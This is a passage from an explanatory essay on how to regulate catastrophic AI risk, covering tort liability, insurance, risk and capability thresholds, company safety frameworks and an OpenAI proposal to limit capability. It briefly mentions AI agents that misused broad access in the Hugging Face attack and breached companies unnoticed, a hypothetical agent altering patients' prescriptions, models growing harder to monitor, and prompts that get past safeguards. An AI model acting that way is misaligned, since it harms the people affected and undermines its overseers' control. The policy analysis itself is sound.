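Shavell found that the legal standard matters. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for harm however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would regard the missing safeguard as negligent, installing it frees the developer from the whole expected payment of $100 million, rather than half of it. The developer would therefore pay up to $100 million for the safeguard, which is still only a tenth of what it is worth. The court also needs to know what reasonable care is for a technology that changes every few months.

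In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should make developers pay for the catastrophe in advance. They would do this by awarding *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In the example, $190 billion of the damage from a disaster would go unpaid, an expected shortfall of $1.9 billion a year. If the same weakness also causes an average of one smaller accident a year, with damage of $20 million, an extra $1.9 billion per accident would cover the shortfall. A safeguard that halves both risks would then save the developer about as much as it saves society.

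The proposal depends on small accidents that share a cause with the large one. If these accidents happen only once every 20 years, the award would have to be $38 billion, which the developer again can't pay. A developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large danger. Weil would therefore concentrate the awards on cases where preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. The attack on Hugging Face looks like such a case, since the damage was limited but the agents had enough access to do much more.

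The law is also an obstacle, because American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 95 times the damage. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and would face the same difficulties as experts. Weil's other proposals, strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous abilities, avoid the two legal limits but not the difficulty of estimating that chance.

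### Nuclear power and the insurers

Nuclear power companies faced the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the worst accidents. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires the owner of a large reactor to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors must share the excess, up to a limit of more than $150 million for each reactor. Together these sources provide about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

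This arrangement gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, because the industry does not pay the full cost of its risks. Removing the cap would not have made the industry able to pay that cost. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, it required only 120 billion yen of insurance or other security per site. In 2016 the government estimated the cost of the accident at 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $200 billion. The operator, TEPCO, survived only because the state lent it money and took control of it.

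A shared fund would cover less in AI because there are only a few leading developers. If five companies each contributed $10 billion, the fund could pay for a quarter of a $200 billion disaster. It would still give the companies a reason to check one another's safeguards, though competition law and trade secrets could make that difficult.

Ordinary insurers have been moving away from open-ended AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred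 million dollars at one company, but not a fault in one model that produced thousands of claims at once.

Insurers do cover more ordinary AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits. But the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, which would pay for 0.15 percent of a $200 billion disaster. Private insurance can therefore give developers a reason to prevent harms that happen often enough to price, but at present it gives them little reason to prevent the largest ones.

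### A separate category or a larger weight?

The argument from unpaid damage supports different rules for catastrophes because lawsuits, which can in principle deal with smaller harms, stop working when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. A government then has to act before the harm, by requiring safeguards, insurance or a fund. The argument therefore implies a different boundary for each developer. A start-up with $50 million could not pay for some accidents that Google's parent company could pay for in a day. A uniform $1 billion line is easier to apply, but it is too high for small developers and probably too low for the largest.

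Option value implies a different boundary, between reversible and irreversible decisions. Releasing downloadable weights would need extra care even if the likely damage were below $1 billion, while a service that the developer can switch off might not, as long as the developer would notice a problem in time. Extinction and permanent loss of control are irreversible however much weight someone gives to future generations.

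The case from mass loss is much weaker. At most it gives each death in a large accident more weight, which would rank catastrophes higher among other harms but wouldn't justify treating them separately. Slovic and his colleagues' point about signals is more useful to regulators, and it applies to incidents of any size. A breach that injures nobody can deserve a full investigation because of what it reveals about future breaches.

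## Setting a limit, and what separate treatment costs

A severity line defines which events count as catastrophic. Deciding whether to release a finished model also requires setting how high a chance of such an event is acceptable and what the developer must do when the chance is higher.

### Limits on risk and limits on ability

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because a regulator can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. Companies that set capability thresholds without such a standard may accept far more danger in one area than in another. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. But estimating risk requires both companies' knowledge of what their models can do and governments' intelligence about who might misuse them.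 An evaluator can test a model's abilities without that intelligence.

They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator defines a risk threshold, works out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and then makes most decisions by testing for those capabilities.

Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack. Analysts think that 20 groups a year make a serious attempt and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The limit then allows the model to raise each group's chance by 1 in 200,000 (0.0001 ÷ 20), which is half the original chance. The capability threshold is therefore a 50 percent increase in a group's chance of success, and evaluators look for a test result that corresponds to it. If safeguards kept 18 of the 20 groups from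 using the model, it could make the other two six times as likely to succeed without exceeding the limit.

The capability threshold will be wrong if the guesses behind it are wrong. If there are actually 200 attempts a year, the model can be allowed to raise each group's chance of success by only 5 percent, and a threshold of 50 percent is ten times too lax. Because such errors are possible, Koessler and colleagues don't want either use of a risk threshold to decide a case automatically. A company that exceeded one might instead have to notify its board or a regulator, or pay for more thorough tests. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the figure, since it involves judgments about the value of a life and how cautious to be under uncertainty.

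Many industries use two risk limits. Regulators forbid an activity if its risk is above the upper limit and accept it if the risk is below the lower one. Between the limits, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This middle range avoids a sudden jump from no duties to a ban, although critics find the phrase vague.

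### Why limits from aviation and nuclear power transfer badly

The table shows some limits that Koessler and colleagues collected from other industries.

| Activity | Limit | Measured per |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft failure that prevents safe flight and landing (US) | 1 in 1 billion | Flight-hour |
| Death of a member of the public from a nuclear plant (UK) | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | Plant-year |
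| Accident that kills 1,000 people, transport of dangerous substances (UK) | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000, acceptable at 1 in 1 million | Year |
| Accident that kills 1,000 people, fixed installations and tunnels (Switzerland) | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion | Year |

Regulators worked out the aviation figure from accident records. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's own systems. New designs therefore had to keep the combined rate of such failures below one per 10 million flight-hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion flight-hours. Language models have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a limit, and nobody can list the ways a general-purpose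 model might contribute to one.

The units don't transfer to language models either. If regulators applied the aviation figure to each request, a service with 100 million requests a day could cause a catastrophe every ten days on average without breaking the limit. The British nuclear figure protects people who live near a plant. In a town of 5,000, an annual risk of 1 in 1 million per person means one expected death every 200 years. Applied to all 8 billion people, the same risk means 8,000 expected deaths a year. A limit on harm within 12 months of a release would suit a company's business cycle, but it could miss a biological weapon that a group took several years to develop with the model's help.

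Unlike aircraft parts, language models also face attackers who search for prompts that get past their safeguards. A failure rate that engineers measured last year may therefore be a poor estimate of next year's.

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, but copying would not settle the limit for AI because existing limits differ so much. The British and Swiss rules in the table differ by a factor of 100,000 on the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Even the most lenient limit would be extremely strict for AI if experts' estimates are right. The biosecurity experts' forecasts implied that AI as good as a top virology team would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. That is 12,000 times the British acceptable limit, for an event 100 times as deadly. The comparison is partly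 unfair, because the forecast covers every AI system in the world and assumes no extra safeguards, while an industrial limit usually covers one site or activity. The forecast is also a guess, while the limit comes from industries with long safety records.

A cost-benefit calculation could produce a limit specific to AI, but AI's benefits are hard to price. Maritime regulators took the ratio of deaths to company revenue in aviation, using revenue as a rough measure of benefit, and applied it to shipping. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances.

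A regulator has to say how much a limit covers, whatever the figure. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. If five AI companies each have four categories of risk, and the limit for each category is 1 in 10,000 a year, the limits together allow about a 1 in 500 chance of a catastrophe each year.

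### Fixed and moving baselines

When AI makes an existing danger worse, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds. They would state the limit in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The limit also needs a baseline, and they find it unclear whether that should include the AI systems already in use, and if so, whether it should include the company's own systems or only its competitors'.

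Under a moving baseline, the total risk can rise without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each promises never to raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by more than a tenth above what the other's latest model already allows. After 20 releases, the chance could be 6.7 times its starting level (1.1<sup>20</sup>). The Frontier Model Forum calls this risk creep. If both companies had measured from the starting year, the same limit would have blocked the second release.

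Moving baselines also fail when two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, because each can correctly argue that attackers could have used the other's model. Neither release would count as a cause of the harm under the "but for" test that lawyers often use, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. The problem could be worse if companies also count the models they expect from competitors. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

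A fixed baseline, by contrast, can be too strict. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, keeping a new one private deprives users of its benefits and stops few attackers. It therefore makes sense to use a moving baseline for decisions about one model and a fixed baseline for the total risk from all models. No single company controls that total, so a regulator would have to monitor it. SB 53 partly does this, because its baseline is what people can find without any foundation model.

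Companies openly tie their own precautions to what others do. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's view that its framework will reduce risk to society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI uses the idea of marginal risk to account for other companies' behaviour. Either position is reasonable for a single company, but if every company waits for the others, none has to act first.

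### What the company frameworks commit to

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) graded the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

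The researchers think a framework should state the maximum risk a company will accept, as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25 percent on this. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without anything an outsider could measure. As a result, the frameworks mostly don't specify what probability of catastrophe a company would accept.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which three of the researchers had helped to write. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and that the grading involved judgment. A simpler count by METR, which Anterola and colleagues cite, makes the companies look better. Of 12 policies, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The two results are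 compatible because a policy's conditions for halting can be too vague to bind anyone. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and it was often unclear who made the final decision.

The law may encourage developers to keep their limits vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but SB 53 doesn't require the framework to contain a numerical limit on risk. A company that promises to stop at a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe gives prosecutors much more to check than one that promises to keep risk "acceptable."

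In February 2026, two months after the assessment, Anthropic rewrote its policy and weakened a fairly clear commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", since the total danger depends on several developers. If the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it. That is a serious argument against stopping alone, but the new condition frees Anthropic from its promise in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Outsiders would also struggle to check the size of its lead.

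Companies have paused work without promising to in advance. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. These decisions suggest that companies will sometimes accept delays for safety, but a regulator can't plan around a pause that depends on a company's judgment at the time.

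### Two models in April 2026

In April 2026, two models with comparable hacking abilities fell under different rules. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity, which required safeguards to be in place before release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did at least as well in AISI's simulated attacks, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The company continued to test for cyber abilities, but Anterola and colleagues note that its policy did not commit it to any safeguards in response.

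Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a stricter limit than OpenAI placed on GPT-5.5. A regulator who ranked the two models by the thresholds they had triggered would therefore have misjudged both their relative danger and the precautions taken. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview by choice and could reverse that decision, whereas OpenAI would have had to change or break its published framework to release GPT-5.5 without safeguards.

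Anterola and colleagues worry that companies with strict triggers will come under pressure to match those with weak ones. They propose a common minimum, which each company could exceed, and a shared way to measure it. For cyberattacks, they think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same harm and could be combined. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies, so a common rule for the most dangerous abilities would take longer.

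### OpenAI's proposal to limit ability itself

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI asked for broader common rules in *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how smart *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to focus on how well people can monitor a model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

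The proposal to limit ability does not depend on a severity line. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Limiting ability could therefore also slow a gradual loss of control, which involves no single event whose severity could be measured. But the proposal includes no figure for the limit, no enforcer and no penalty. It leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

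It does suggest a measure, *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this measure. The log perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and then to below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent, then 40 percent, and now at least 45 percent.

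These small improvements accompanied enormous changes in what the models could do, including their recent abilities in cybersecurity. Pachocki acknowledges that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so someone who sets a limit at 0.75 can't know what dangers lie on either side of it. Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

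In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz considers the measure useful but notes that it covers only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores in OpenAI's data, although they are almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

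Scores also vary with the data and with how a company divides text into tokens. Microsoft's AI chief similarly objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. An outside body could reduce this problem by testing every model on the same secret text and adjusting for token length. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. This objection matters less for safety, because a model can be dangerous in one field and unreliable in others.

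Perplexity therefore seems better suited to serve as an early sign that a model needs closer testing, which is how current laws use training computation. It would improve on computation by also reflecting training methods that get more ability from the same computing power. OpenAI itself wants to use it alongside other evaluations.

### Harms below the line and cases that fall short

Events just below a rule's severity threshold get less attention. Under California's definition, a chemical attack carried out with expert help from a model is catastrophic if it seriously injures 51 people, but a similar attack that kills 45 people and injures nobody else is not. The developer might not have to report the second attack, since the Act's lower reporting thresholds mainly concern stolen weights, loss of control and deception.

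The harm in that gap can be large. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.2, events that cost between $100 million and $1 billion make up about 94 percent of all events above $100 million and cause about 37 percent of the losses from them. A regulator could narrow the gap by increasing a developer's duties in steps, for example with a report after five deaths, an outside investigation after 20 and possible limits on the model after 50. Each step creates another boundary, but crossing it changes the developer's duties less than crossing a single limit would.

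A separate category also gives companies a reason to argue that their case is outside it. Suppose the limit is a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and a company's honest estimate is 2 in 10,000, which could be three times too high or too low. The company could defend any figure from about 0.7 to 6 in 10,000, and it can release the model if it picks one below 1 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates themselves or require companies to use outside assessors. Manipulation would also be harder if separate assessors each estimated one stage of an attack, because none of them could see how their answer would affect the total. Each estimate would have to be for attackers who have completed the earlier stages.

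The changed wording of Anthropic's higher biological threshold suggests that capability thresholds leave room for the same kind of argument. When the evidence on its lower threshold was unclear, Anthropic instead assumed that a model had crossed it. A company can accept that approach when the consequence is a filter that annoys some researchers, but it will resist much harder when the consequence is a ban. The highest-stakes decisions therefore most need an outside judge.

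### Incidents that nobody has to report

California, New York and Illinois require the developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. An October 2026 memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, drew attention to AI incidents outside those companies, which nobody is required to report. Suppose a hospital runs an agent built on a downloaded model, and the agent changes 30 patients' prescriptions. The model's developer cannot see what happens on the hospital's computers. The hospital may have to report the injuries under medical rules, but it may not have to say whether an AI agent was involved.

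Outside reports can reveal what a developer has missed, as Hugging Face's disclosure did in July. But victims often can't report AI's role, because they don't know about it or haven't noticed the incident. The first two companies that Anthropic reached about its models' breaches had noticed nothing. A good reporting system would therefore need to accept partial accounts from many people and have staff who could connect them. American aviation has a similar confidential system, run by NASA, where pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near misses.

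These gaps also weaken the rules for catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to make risk estimates more reliable. If regulators record only what frontier companies must report, they will lack much of the evidence they need to set a limit.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics of a separate category often argue that attention to possible catastrophes distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, people read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe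 made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophic ones throughout.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination. But the experiments measured what people said after reading a few headlines. They did not test the effects of years of coverage, how governments and companies divide their budgets, or how governments write laws.

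Money and staff devoted to one danger are unavailable for others, even though worrying about one doesn't make people worry less about another. If a safety team has 40 people and moves ten of them from fraud to biological weapons, 30 are left for everything else. The move may still be right if the ten prevent more harm in their new work. A legislature's staff and time for hearings are also limited, though concern about a dramatic danger could also lead it to pass a law that covers ordinary harms. To look for either effect, researchers could compare changes in regulators' spending and new bills on hiring, fraud and privacy between states that adopted catastrophe laws and similar states that did not.
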